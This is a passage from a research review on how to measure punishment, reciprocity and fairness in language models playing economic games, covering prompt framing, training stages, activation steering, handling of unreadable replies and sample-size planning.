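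Self-protection can produce the same numbers as punishment. A player who expects another defection gets 1 point by defecting and nothing by cooperating, so it has reason to defect even if it has no wish to punish. This is a serious problem here because Claude Opus 4.6 played only against programs with fixed strategies. One of them always defected, so defecting was the best response to it. The published percentages pool all the programs, so we can't tell from them how much of the withholding was defensive.

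Claude did not maximise its earnings in the last round. It cooperated 56.9 percent of the time, even though defecting always earns more in that round and the partner can't retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated at least 54 percent of the time in every earlier round but never in the last. Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, or it may fail to reason that it would earn more by defecting at the end. In either case, it could still be defecting against defectors only to protect itself.

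The earlier game avoids this problem in the version where the model can grant a bonus. The partner has already chosen and can't hurt the model later, and the model loses 6 points if it withholds the bonus. If Claude Opus 4.6 still withheld the bonus from selfish partners much more often than from generous ones, self-protection could not explain the difference.

A single measure of reciprocity would have given a misleading picture of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The model removed points in every trial of *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, which suggests strong negative reciprocity. In the repeated games, however, it usually defected regardless of what its partner had done. The two experiments differ in payoffs, prompts and many other ways, and the always-punishing result is hard to interpret because the model never faced a generous partner in those trials.

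### Choosing allocations without a word for punishment

The allocation form removes the word "punish" and the separate punishment option. Cook and colleagues come closest to testing this form, because their models simply divided a sum of money and kept all of it if the other player objected. Most models offered close to half. The main exception besides Gemma 3 was Llama 4 Maverick, which usually offered almost nothing.

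If taken literally, the preferences that Cook and colleagues estimated would lead to a lot of punishment. They report the dislike of being behind as logarithms, which convert to values from 1.1 to 3.3 for the nine models they could fit, compared with about 0.49 for people. All nine models are above one third, the level above which they should prefer (0, 0) to (8, 2).

But this prediction relies on a part of the formula that the experiment hardly tested. A model that divides the money falls behind only if it gives away more than half, which is costly in itself. The high estimates show that models avoid giving away too much, but not that they would pay to reduce the payoff of someone who had taken too much. Also, sharing equally makes the other player better off, whereas choosing (0, 0) makes the proposer worse off. An act-averse model could therefore be very generous when dividing money and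 still refuse to choose (0, 0).

Cook and colleagues reframed their own game as a currency trade. A trader with a position worth 100,000 dollars can offer it to a buyer at a discount, and receives the full value if the buyer refuses. The discount corresponds to the share offered to the other player in the original game, so the payoff structure is unchanged. Offers generally fell towards zero, and both Llama 4 models offered nothing. The models' apparent generosity therefore depended heavily on the kind of decision they were presented with.

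Even the grammar of the prompt affected some models. Mistral Small 3.1 offered roughly 16 percent when the prompt addressed it directly as a participant and 44 percent when the prompt told it to play "Player A". Experiments that reframe a punishment game should keep such details fixed. Otherwise, a change in the punishment rate could come from the role rather than the form of punishment.

A successful reframing can be hard to interpret. The models' written reasoning suggests that the currency version worked partly by making them less likely to recall research on economic games. Replacing "accept or reject" with a choice between allocations could have the same effect. If a model then punished more, the new wording might have removed an aversion to harming the proposer, or it might have kept the model from recognising the ultimatum game and recalling the textbook answer. An experimenter could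 ask separate copies of the model which game each prompt resembles, then check whether the new wording still increases punishment when the copies recognise both versions equally often.

The effect of small changes in the labels could also be mistaken for an effect of the form. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' moral choices were highly sensitive to changes as simple as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". The allocation form needs labels, so each division should appear under each label and in each position equally often.

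### Reframings nobody has tried on models

Most of the comparisons described here have not been tested on models. No published experiment appears to compare rejecting an offer with paying to remove the same points, as Eriksson and colleagues did with people, or to compare either of these with choosing (0, 0) over (8, 2). Comparisons that involve burning one's own points, or replacing a penalty with a missed bonus, also appear to be missing. Experimenters have asked models to state a minimum acceptable offer and to respond to actual offers, but in different studies with different models and prompts.

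GPT-4o would be a good model to start with because its second-party punishment rate is low and has room to rise. The missed-bonus version would show whether it will leave a selfish partner with 170 points instead of 200 when it doesn't have to take points away. The experiment would also need trials with a generous partner and the same starting and final points. If GPT-4o withheld the bonus equally often from selfish and generous partners, a high rate would reflect a preference for doing nothing and wouldn't be evidence of reciprocity.

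## Can low punishment be traced to harm-avoidance training?

The evidence so far doesn't show that harm-avoidance training causes low punishment. Three papers from 2026 compare language models at different stages of training, but none reports how often the models themselves punish or reject offers. One result suggests that a model's caution about harm may not extend to taking away points in a game. Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeatedly declined to act out an experiment with electric shocks, but it punished a selfish partner in 92 of 100 trials of an economic game.

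### An experiment that could answer the question

A convincing experiment would start with a model that follows instructions but has had no harm-avoidance training. The experimenter would train one copy to avoid harm and a second copy, for the same amount of time, on ordinary requests. The second copy is a control, since further training of any kind can change how a model plays. Both copies would then play the same game, worded in several ways.

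Suppose a selfish partner keeps 50 points and the model can give up 6 points to remove 30 of them. Before the extra training, the model has *k* = 0.3, *f* = 0.06 and no aversion to the word "punish" or to taking points. The table shows how often it punishes if the training changes only one thing.

| Effect of the training | "Punish", selfish partner | "Remove 30 points", selfish partner | Withholding a bonus, selfish partner | "Remove 30 points", generous partner |
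|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 77% | 77% | 14% |
| Adds a penalty for the word (*b* = 3) | 14% | 77% | 77% | 14% |
| Adds a penalty for taking points (*a* = 0.1) | 14% | 14% | 77% | 1% |
| Removes the weight on unfairness (*f* = 0) | 14% | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Raises the weight on the model's own points (*k* = 0.8) | 14% | 14% | 14% | 1% |

With the word "punish" and a selfish partner, all four changes lower punishment to 14 percent. An experimenter who used only that version would learn that the training reduced punishment, but not why.

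Comparing a base model with the finished assistant is easier, because some developers publish both. But the assistant has also learned to follow instructions, to be polite and often to reason before answering, and any of these could change its punishment rate. The base model may also fail to give a valid answer. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) normally ended their prompts with an unfinished line of structured text for the model to complete. When they used a looser ending, the probability the models assigned to valid answers fell from about 90 percent to below 10 percent, and a rejection rate calculated from so small a share would mean very little.

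Even if post-training lowers punishment, harm avoidance may not be the reason. Shapira and colleagues cite a standard result that, in the ideal case, training on human ratings multiplies the original probability of each reply by exp(*r*/*β*), where *r* is the reply's score and *β* sets how closely the model must stay to its earlier behaviour. When the model chooses between punishing and doing nothing, this changes *V*, the net value of punishing, by the difference between the two scores divided by *β*. If punishing scores 0.3 lower and *β* is 0.1, *V* falls by 3 and the punishment rate drops from 77 to 14 percent. The drop is the same whether raters scored punishment lower because they found it harmful, rude or unprofitable.

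### Cooperation at three stages of training

*COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of open-weight models at three stages: the base model, after training on example replies, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played one another for 200 rounds in seven games, and could see either the last 2 rounds or the last 40.

With 40 rounds visible, the trained models cooperated much less than the base models. In one game, each player could pay to benefit two others. The base models did so about 54 percent of the time, compared with 13 to 16 percent after training on example replies and 9 to 12 percent after the final training stage. Across six games, seeing 40 rounds instead of 2 lowered cooperation by an average of about 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 points after training on example replies and 11 points after the final stage.

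None of the games has an option to punish or reject, so the experiment measured only cooperation. A player can respond to a defector by withholding cooperation, but less cooperation could also mean that the models had become more selfish.

A separate test makes pure selfishness less likely. Liu and colleagues asked the trained models for one decision, with or without records of earlier public goods games. When told that this was the last round, the models contributed 16 percentage points less with the records than without them after training on example replies, and 12 points less after the final stage. A purely selfish player would contribute nothing in the last round either way. The models may have been withholding from players who had contributed little, but the averages combine records of all kinds, and the effect varied greatly between model families. Liu and colleagues did not give the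 base models this test, so it can't show whether training created the response.

The results are also hard to connect to harm avoidance. Training increased the effect of a longer history by 10 points, about 7 of which had already appeared after training on example replies. Neither stage consists only of harm-avoidance training, and the DeepSeekMath family is specialised in mathematics. Liu and colleagues followed another family through seven stages and found that later training to follow instructions raised cooperation again. An experimenter who compared only the first and last models would miss such reversals.

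### Predicting when people reject

Shapira and colleagues studied rejection by people rather than by models. They tested how well 120 pairs of base and post-trained models predicted 10,050 human decisions. In their bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum that loses value each round. For each offer a person received, the researchers compared the probability the model assigned to "accept" with the person's actual choice. The base model predicted better than its post-trained counterpart in 75 of 79 bargaining comparisons, and in 213 of 235 comparisons across all the games.

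The researchers argue that raters reward cooperative and fair replies, so training makes models worse at anticipating people's retaliation. This is plausible, but their measure can't show whether the trained models predict less rejection. They used a correlation, which depends on how the predictions rise and fall with people's choices, not on the predictions' average level. Suppose a base model gives three offers acceptance probabilities of 20, 50 and 80 percent, and the assistant gives them 60, 75 and 90 percent. Both have the same correlation with human decisions, although the base model predicts an average rejection rate of 50 percent and the assistant predicts 25 percent.

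A model could also correctly predict that most people refuse an offer of 2 points out of 10 and still accept that offer itself. And rejecting an early offer in this game leads to a counteroffer, so the rejection may be a bargaining move rather than a punishment.

The trained models predicted better in the first round of bargaining, by 61 comparisons to 32, and in single-round games, by 57 to 14. In the single-round games, their predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only its own choice. If post-training moves a model's own choices in the same direction, it could make the model reject fewer offers in the ultimatum game by teaching it the textbook answer, which is to accept. This is an extrapolation, because the single-round games did not include the ultimatum game.

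*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested models more broadly, using records from 208,021 participants in hundreds of experiments. Almost every post-trained model predicted people's responses worse than its base model did. The average differences were small: 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images. Since training for such different purposes had similar effects, harm-avoidance training is unlikely to be the main cause of the worse predictions.

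Binz and colleagues don't report separate results for punishment or rejection. A model that punishes too often also predicts people badly, so a less human-like model isn't necessarily more lenient. The models acting as onlookers in *Outraged AI* punished more than people did, even though all four were assistants. The gap between base and post-trained models grew in newer generations of Alibaba's Qwen, from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Comparing older models may therefore understate how much post-training changes current ones.

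### Does cooperative training make agents less greedy?

Binz and colleagues describe their result as a form of "alignment tax", a loss of some ability through post-training. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) suggest a similar loss in the ultimatum game, where models trained to cooperate may be unable to play selfish characters convincingly.

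Yadav and colleagues had six models play 2,700 games in which a proposer and a responder divided 10 dollars, with each agent told to be greedy, fair or selfless. If the responder rejected an offer, the proposer could make another, for up to five rounds. Both players got nothing only if they never agreed. Greedy proposers ended with 60 to 64 percent of the money on average, although the researchers expected greedy people to take at least 70 percent. The researchers hypothesise that training for cooperation made the agents less greedy.

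The 70 percent figure is a rule of thumb for opening offers, whereas the 60 to 64 percent is what proposers kept after bargaining, so ordinary concessions could explain some of the difference. They probably don't explain all of it, because the greedy agents' opening offers also missed their target by more than the fair agents' offers did.

The selfless agents are a bigger problem for a harm-avoidance explanation. They too behaved less extremely than the researchers expected, but an aversion to harming others gives a model no reason to be less generous. A preference for roughly equal splits would explain both results better. The greedy proposers also weren't refusing to be greedy, since they chose a greedy strategy for their opening offer in 896 of 899 games.

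All six models had been through post-training, so the experiment can't show what that training changed. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge this and say the pattern could instead come from the models' pretraining data. The experiment also doesn't measure how readily a model rejects when it has no assigned character. In October 2026, the researchers corrected an analysis that had included combinations of character and strategy that never occurred. The correction strengthened the finding that agents behave more as expected when they follow their assigned character, but added no evidence about training.

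### Electric shocks and unfair offers

If harm-avoidance training discourages harmful acts in general, models that are reluctant to hurt someone in one task should also reject fewer unfair offers. *Assessing Social Alignment* (Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues, 2024) tested models on both an ultimatum game and a version of Stanley Milgram's 1963 obedience experiment, in which an authority tells a "teacher" to give a "learner" stronger and stronger electric shocks for wrong answers. At 315 volts, the learner pounds on the wall and stops responding. The model writes what the teacher does at each step, and a separate model call checks whether the teacher has stopped.

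Only three models have results for both tasks. Llama 3.3 stopped earliest on average, at level 24.6, followed by GPT-4o at 29.4 and DeepSeek-V3 at 33.4. In the ultimatum game, all three resembled people fairly closely, although they switched more abruptly from rejecting to accepting as the offer rose. These results don't clearly show that the models that stopped harming earlier also rejected less. But three models are too few to rule out a link, and even a perfect match between the two rankings would occur by chance one time in six.

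Zakazov and colleagues dropped Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the obedience task because it kept writing replies such as "I apologize, but I can't pretend". Yet in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, the same model removed points in nearly every trial. If harm avoidance caused the refusals, it did not stop the model from taking points. The words "can't pretend" suggest that the model may also have been refusing the role-play itself.

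Within a single model, GPT-4o, the two behaviours did change together. When the prompt described the teacher as extremely agreeable, GPT-4o stopped at level 5.5 on average, compared with 33.9 when the teacher was extremely disagreeable. In the ultimatum game, more agreeable characters generally accepted more offers. An aversion to harm could explain both changes, but an agreeable character might also accept an offer to go along with the proposer.

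Zakazov and colleagues cite research that found a different relationship between these behaviours in people, with more agreeable people accepting more unfair offers but also giving stronger shocks. A person who goes along with others may accept a proposer's unfair offer and also obey an experimenter's cruel order. Refusing to shock someone also requires disobedience, so it is a poor measure of why someone accepts an unfair offer.

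The most useful comparison in the experiment may be between two versions of GPT-4o, from May and August 2024. The later version was less willing to carry out violent acts, and the researchers suggest that changes after the initial training caused this. If they had also given both versions the ultimatum game, they could have checked whether rejections fell along with the shocks. Even then, OpenAI might have changed more between the versions than the model's willingness to do harm.

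### Steering a model from the inside

Researchers can also alter a model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading a prompt and choosing a word. Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, with Llama 3.3 as an ultimatum responder. The model normally began to accept offers above about 30 of 100 tokens. They recorded its activations and trained a simple classifier to find the direction that best separated accepted offers from rejected ones. They could then move the acceptance threshold to values from 30 to 60 by adding different amounts of that direction to the activations.

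With a threshold of 60, the model rejects even an equal split, so harm-avoidance training evidently hasn't made it incapable of rejecting offers. But the experiment doesn't explain why the threshold is normally 30, because it steers the model's choice without identifying the cause.

Fan and colleagues label accepted offers "high altruism" and rejected ones "low altruism". These labels are questionable because a selfish responder would also accept, since accepting earns more than rejecting. The accepted offers were also larger, so the direction may represent the size of the offer. Steering might then work by making the model respond to an offer of 20 as it normally would to an offer of 40. To separate these possibilities, the researchers could hold the offer fixed and vary only whether a person or a random draw had chosen it.

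They also used a tool that breaks activations down into thousands of features with short descriptions. In the ultimatum game, the most active features concerned payoffs, cooperation versus competition, and the language of negotiation. In a separate lottery game, the model was only choosing between a guaranteed 50 tokens and a gamble, yet one of the ten most active features was described as "The assistant is explaining why it cannot fulfill an unethical request". A feature like this in a punishment game would therefore be weak evidence that the model was avoiding harm.

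*Sparks of Rationality* found that steering models towards sadness or disgust made them reject more offers, but this result is also hard to interpret. It matches what psychologists have found in people, and the paper points out that the ultimatum game is widely studied and that these emotional effects probably appear in the models' training text. The steering may have made the models more likely to reproduce a known result, instead of changing their aversion to unfair offers.

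A test of harm avoidance would have to steer something more specific. A model's judgement that an act is harmful may be separate from its tendency to refuse. If a model is averse to taking points, weakening its judgement that doing so is harmful should make it punish more. Weakening only its tendency to refuse might reduce the number of unparsed answers without changing its choice between punishing and doing nothing.

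Such a test also needs to measure the effect of steering on unrelated tasks. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with a direction derived from the difference between generous and selfish choices in a dictator game, which it applies to choices about risk and delay and to reasoning questions with no social content. If steering against harm avoidance changed a model's risky choices as much as its punishment, the change in punishment would be little evidence that harm avoidance explains low punishment.

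Versions of open-weight models that no longer refuse requests are imperfect controls, because they can differ from the originals in other ways. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, found that two such models were 7 and 12 percentage points more likely than the originals to predict that a share price would rise, although the originals had never refused that task. Differences of this size could easily be mistaken for an effect of harm avoidance on punishment. They would also be hard to correct for, because one of the modified models was more confident in its predictions than its original and the other was less confident.

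## What can a low punishment rate tell us about a model's reciprocity?

A low punishment rate is weak evidence about a model's reciprocity, because the instructions can matter more than the partner's behavior. In one experiment, after a partner defected, GPT-4o cooperated 95 percent of the time under one set of instructions and 2 percent under another, although the payoffs were identical. The main objection to looking for a hidden cause of low punishment is that reluctance to harm others may itself be a social preference. If it is, an experimenter would be right to take a low rate as a fact about the model's preferences.

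### Is reluctance to harm a social preference?

Research on people gives the objection some support. In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) call an aversion to harming others a core component of human morality. They had earlier found that most people are more averse to inflicting pain on others than on themselves.

Such an aversion may also make people punish less. Cerit, Schuur and colleagues (2015), in *Tryptophan supplementation and the response to unfairness in healthy volunteers*, cite experiments in which people rejected fewer unfair ultimatum offers after a single dose of citalopram, a drug that acts on the brain chemical serotonin, and more when their serotonin was depleted. Perhaps serotonin makes people more reluctant to cause harm. But *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* describes a broader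 hypothesis, that serotonin makes people hold back from any action when they expect something unpleasant. Cerit and colleagues also found no significant overall effect on rejections when they gave 47 volunteers either tryptophan, a supplement meant to raise serotonin, or a placebo for six days.

The opposing argument is that a preference about outcomes must stay the same when the same outcomes are described differently. A player who will leave a partner with 170 points by withholding a bonus, but not by removing 30 points, can't be acting on a preference about the partner's payoff. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) turns this requirement into a test, which a model passes if its choices stay the same when the prompt changes but the payoffs don't. Using other researchers' published rates, it estimates that describing a game as sharing between friends rather than as business raises models'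 cooperation by 31 percentage points.

People's choices can also depend on more than payoffs. Capraro and colleagues review an experiment in which many people gave up money they could have gained by lying, but chose differently between the same payoffs when no lie was involved. Capraro describes another game, in which a player either gives 13 cents to each of three people, including themselves, or takes 15 cents and gives the others 23 and 13. Calling one division "nice" and the other "not nice" strongly affected which one people chose. Capraro calls the motive behind such choices a moral preference, a wish to do the right thing that doesn't depend only on payoffs. A model that won't take points from anyone could have such a preference.

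Moral preferences don't seem to explain why people reject unfair offers. Of 176 people Capraro asked, 72 percent said that the morally right minimum to accept was half. But in the main experiment, moral preferences had no causal effect on people's choices in the ultimatum game, and inequity aversion explained their rejections better. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model, in which responders reject positive offers if and only if they dislike getting less than the other player. The researchers equate this dislike with spite, and moral concern can only amplify it. But they define moral concern as asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way, so their result doesn't cover reluctance to harm. Better evidence on that comes from the experiment by Eriksson and colleagues, where people punished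 less when punishing meant reducing someone's payoff.

Reluctance to harm changes what we can infer from an accepted offer. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a responder offered 2 points out of 10 rejects if *A*, its dislike of being behind, is above one third. If the responder also loses *a* for each of the 8 points that a rejection takes from the proposer, it rejects only if *A* is above (2 + 8*a*)/6, which is two thirds when *a* is 0.25. A responder with an *A* of 0.5 would then accept, and an experimenter who considered only payoffs would conclude that its *A* was below one third.

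So the objection is partly right. A model that seldom takes points from others may have a real preference against doing so, but its low punishment rate doesn't show that it is indifferent to unfair treatment.

This defence works much better for act aversion than for the word trigger. A model that avoids removing points, whatever the option is called, has a stable tendency that helps predict what it will do in the next game. If a model removes points once the word "punish" is gone from the option, it evidently isn't averse to removing them. One could still call its reaction a preference about language, since *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence* argues that the description of an action belongs in the utility function, but in people, labels seem to work by changing what they think is right. If a model punishes far more under one name than another, even when the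 prompt explains exactly what the option does, neither rate alone is a good measure of its reciprocity.

### The same game with different instructions

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, gave GPT-4o three games, each with six sets of payoffs, in 50 sessions. One was a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. With one set of payoffs, each player gets 45 points if both cooperate. If the first player defects and the second cooperates, the first gets 90 points and the second gets 10. If both defect, each gets 15. Defecting in response to defection is withholding, but it also earns the second player 5 more points than cooperating would.

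The games came from Boris van Leeuwen and Ingela Alger's experiment with 112 people. Lu and colleagues used a refined version of its instructions for most of their work and checked the results with the original instructions. They also tried two variants of the refined instructions, one telling GPT-4o to be purely self-interested and the other telling it to weigh moral considerations. The figures in the table are averages over the six sets of payoffs, except in the last row.

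| Behaviour | People | GPT-4o, refined prompt | GPT-4o, original instructions | GPT-4o, self-interested prompt | GPT-4o, moral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates after the partner cooperated | 31% | 98% | 95% | 100% | 99% |
| Cooperates after the partner defected | 6% | 2% | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 25 | 96 | 0 | 66 | 99 |
| Accepts ultimatum offers | 91% | 92% | 92% | 95% | 52% |
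| Accepts 15 points when the proposer keeps 85 | 81% | 54% | 54% | 74% | 0% |

GPT-4o appears to have no reciprocity under the original instructions, because it treats cooperators and defectors alike, but it looks like an almost perfect reciprocator under the refined prompt. Lu and colleagues describe their results as robust to this change, which is true of most of their measures but not of cooperation after a defection.

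The refined prompt tells the model to decide "based on what you think will maximize your points", which the original instructions don't say about choices in the games. Defecting against a defector earns more points, so this sentence could explain why cooperation with defectors dropped from 95 to 2 percent, but the results from the moral and self-interested prompts, which both omit it, don't fit that explanation well. GPT-4o almost never cooperated with a defector under the moral prompt, even though that prompt tells it not to be purely self-interested. The self-interested prompt tells it to earn as many points as possible, yet it gave up points to cooperate with 34 percent of defectors.

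The original instructions are also much longer. They tell participants to raise a hand if they have a question, describe the payoffs with letters before any numbers, and explain that each situation probably involves a different partner. A point is worth 0.17 euros, compared with 50 cents in the refined prompt. That difference is an unlikely cause, because GPT-4o cooperated with only 8 percent of defectors when a point was worth 50 dollars, and with 4 percent when it was worth 5,000. Lu and colleagues did not test the other differences separately.

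The answer format may also have influenced GPT-4o's choices. It answered each question with 1 or 0, and 1 always stood for the cooperative or accepting choice. With the original instructions, it answered 1 an average of at least 92 percent of the time for every type of decision. A model that had lost track of long instructions and usually answered 1 would produce much the same numbers. The prompt for the prisoner's dilemma also includes a sample answer that starts with 1, 1, 0, which means cooperating first, cooperating with a cooperator and defecting against a defector. GPT-4o usually made these same choices with the refined prompt. An experimenter could check both possibilities by swapping the meanings of 1 and 0 and varying the sample answer.

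A loaded name for the option didn't cause the change, because the options were called LEFT, RIGHT, NORTH, SOUTH, EAST and WEST under both sets of instructions. Harm avoidance is also a doubtful explanation of the 95 percent, since the same model with the same instructions rejected 46 percent of the worst ultimatum offers. Each rejection took 75 points from the proposer and 5 from the model.

The average acceptance rate hides this willingness to punish. GPT-4o accepted 92 percent of ultimatum offers and people accepted 91 percent, but GPT-4o rejected the worst offer more than twice as often as people did and rejected almost no others. With the moral prompt, it rejected the worst offer every time. These results are hard to reconcile with a strong, fixed aversion to lowering another player's payoff.

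The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini accepted every ultimatum offer and almost never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, even with a cooperative partner. Lu and colleagues interpret this as rational self-interest. But the refined prompt included an instruction to maximise their points, so the models may just have been following it. As an onlooker in *Outraged AI*, o3-mini punished more than people did.

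### How a wording effect can look like a preference

Lu and colleagues summarised GPT-4o's choices with Fehr and Schmidt's formula, to which they added a weight on moral concern and a measure of randomness. They estimated *A*, the dislike of being behind, at 0.035 for GPT-4o and 0.16 for people, and *B*, the dislike of being ahead, at 0.61 for GPT-4o and 0.24 for people. Taken literally, these estimates mean that GPT-4o's choices give little weight to avoiding a smaller payoff than its partner's and a lot to avoiding a larger one. With a *B* above 0.5, a player who is ahead would give away points until both were equal, because each point given lowers the player's total by 1 and narrows the gap by 2.

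The formula has no term for the wording of the prompt. If the instructions change what the model chooses, the change shows up in the estimates as a preference or as randomness. For example, a player facing a defector in the game above scores 10 − 80*A* for cooperating and 15 for defecting. Without the moral term, cooperating is better only if *A* is below −0.0625, which means the player enjoys being behind. For cooperating to be better under all six sets of payoffs, *A* would have to be below −0.25. With the original instructions, GPT-4o cooperated with defectors at least 86 percent of the time under every set.

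GPT-4o's ultimatum choices imply a different value. When the proposer keeps 85 points, accepting scores 15 − 70*A* and rejecting scores 10, because in this version both players still get 10 after a rejection. The responder is indifferent when *A* is about 0.07, which fits GPT-4o's near-even split between accepting and rejecting. No single value of *A* describes both games under the original instructions, but the estimation would still produce one, and an experimenter could easily mistake it for a measure of envy.

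Lu and colleagues used the refined prompt for their published estimates, which they warn against interpreting psychologically. They call them "pseudo-true values", which summarise behaviour within an assumed formula. The warning is sensible, because the estimates have not been stable. In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, three of the same researchers, Chen, Hansen and Lu, give an *A* of 0.18 and a *B* of 0.67 for GPT-4o and describe its envy as close to human levels. Their essay cites a 2025 version of the paper, so the figures may come from an earlier analysis. The difference matters because a responder offered 20 points out of 100 in this game should reject if *A* is above 0.17.

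*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) finds a similar pattern in Google's Gemma, which accepted almost any positive offer and had a *B* of about 0.54. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a responder whose smallest acceptable offer is *s* out of *p* has an *A* of *s*/(*p* − 2*s*). Accepting 1 point out of 100 implies an *A* of about 0.01. Anything that discourages rejection lowers *s* and therefore *A*, whether it is indifference to unfairness, aversion to harm or familiarity with the textbook answer.

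Random errors are easier to separate from preferences than the effects of wording are. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates preferences together with a lapse rate, the share of choices that don't reflect the model's preferences. If a model with no wish to punish picks at random between two options 10 percent of the time, it will punish in 5 percent of trials. A lapse rate can account for those trials, but not for a wording that pushes the model in the same direction every time. To measure that effect, the experimenter needs to estimate preferences separately for each wording and report how much they differ.

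### Replies without a readable choice

If 10 percent of all replies punish and the experimenter's program can't read another 20 percent, the true punishment rate is between 10 and 30 percent, depending on how many of the unreadable replies also punish. Dropping the unreadable replies assumes that they punish at the same rate as the readable ones, which is least plausible when the wording of the punishment option made them unreadable.

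Unreadable replies can also hide whether a wording raises or lowers punishment. Suppose that when the prompt says "punish", a model punishes in 10 percent of its replies and another 20 percent are unreadable. When the prompt says "remove points", it punishes in 18 percent and another 2 percent are unreadable. The true punishment rate is then between 10 and 30 percent for "punish" and between 18 and 20 percent for "remove points", so the word "punish" could have lowered the rate or raised it.

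Unreadable replies can be this common. In *AMEL* (2026), a test of how earlier messages influence models' judgements, the program that read the replies couldn't find a yes or no in 7.1 percent of 84,088 of them. The rate was 28.4 percent for Qwen3 30B, 22.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.05 percent for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Many of the unreadable replies from Qwen and Claude were conditional answers beginning with phrases like "This depends on". The paper recalculates its main result under two extreme assumptions about what the unreadable replies would have been. This is a good way to handle them in economic games too.

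Filling in missing answers with the most common one is riskier. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, leaves unreadable replies out of its main analysis and fills them in with the most common answer as a check. In a game where most replies don't punish, this method would count every refusal to answer as a decision not to punish.

The reason a reply is unreadable also matters. In Huang's study of moral dilemmas, the program flagged 121 replies from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as refusals, but in 118 of them the model had discussed the question and only declined to answer it on a numerical scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did refuse two dilemmas about veterinary care, depending on its settings. It refused none of 480 trials with a fixed budget for extended reasoning, but at least 471 with reasoning switched off or at low effort. Experimenters therefore have to report the model's name, the date and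 the reasoning settings.

Comparisons between training stages need the same care. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) finds that base models give invalid answers significantly more often than models trained to follow instructions, but a few of the trained models' invalid answers are refusals. A single count of unparsed answers would combine base models' failures to follow the format with trained models' refusals.

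A refusal can also contain a number that looks like an answer. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) leaves out numbers that GPT-5 gave while declining a question, because they answered a different question. In a punishment game, a model might write that it would rather not punish anyone but that 3 points would be proportionate, and a program that searches for numbers would record a punishment of 3. The same study shows why experimenters should keep every full reply. Because of a fault, its program had stored ratings for only 15.6 percent of 67,340 GPT-5 replies, and the researchers had already based hypotheses on the resulting figures. They could correct the figures because they had saved the replies.

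The clearest solution is to report refusals separately. Suppose that of 100 replies, 10 contain a punishment, 70 don't, 15 are refusals to play and 5 are unclear. The refusal rate is 15 percent. Among the other 85 replies, between 10 and 15 contain a punishment, depending on how the unclear ones are counted, so the punishment rate is 12 to 18 percent.

### What a sound measurement needs

The experimenter should script the partner's moves so that the model plays one partner who defects and another who is generous, at the same prices. Only the difference in how the model treats the two partners shows whether it is responding to how they treated it.

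Rewarding, withholding and punishing also need separate scores. The table shows two hypothetical models that both punish selfish partners 12 percent of the time.

| Response | Model C, generous partner | Model C, selfish partner | Model D, generous partner | Model D, selfish partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays to reward the partner | 30% | 30% | 70% | 5% |
| Withholds cooperation | 40% | 40% | 10% | 85% |
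| Pays to punish the partner | 12% | 12% | 1% | 12% |

Model C treats both partners alike, so its punishment isn't reciprocal. Model D responds strongly to how its partner behaves, but mostly by giving or withholding benefits. An experimenter who measured only punishment of selfish partners would see no difference between the two models.

Researchers should test the punishment option under several names while keeping the alternative's name the same. They should also paraphrase the rest of the prompt in several ways, since other words can change the answers too. In *Fair Like Us?* (2026), models judged fewer divisions fair when the question used "fair" than when it used "acceptable". People are similarly sensitive to the wording, and advanced reasoning models were less affected. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) compares prompts that ask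 models to choose for themselves with prompts that ask them to predict other people's preferences. Most models' answers changed little between the two, but GPT-5.4 shifted between self-interested and prosocial answers when the options were in their standard order.

At least one version should keep the final payoffs but remove the act of taking points, for example by letting the model withhold a bonus. This version also needs both partners, in case the model prefers to do nothing.

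Scaling the payoffs is another useful check. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) points out that multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves the underlying preferences unchanged. If giving up 6 points to remove 30 becomes giving up 60 to remove 300, and all the other payoffs also grow tenfold, a model that preferred to punish should still prefer it. It may punish more consistently, because larger differences in value leave less room for random choices. But if it switches from usually punishing to usually not punishing, a stable preference over payoffs doesn't explain the change.

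### How many trials, and how many prompts?

Suppose a model punishes 10 percent of the time with one name for the option and 20 percent with another. An experimenter who wants an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference, at the usual 5 percent significance level, needs roughly this many trials with each name:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

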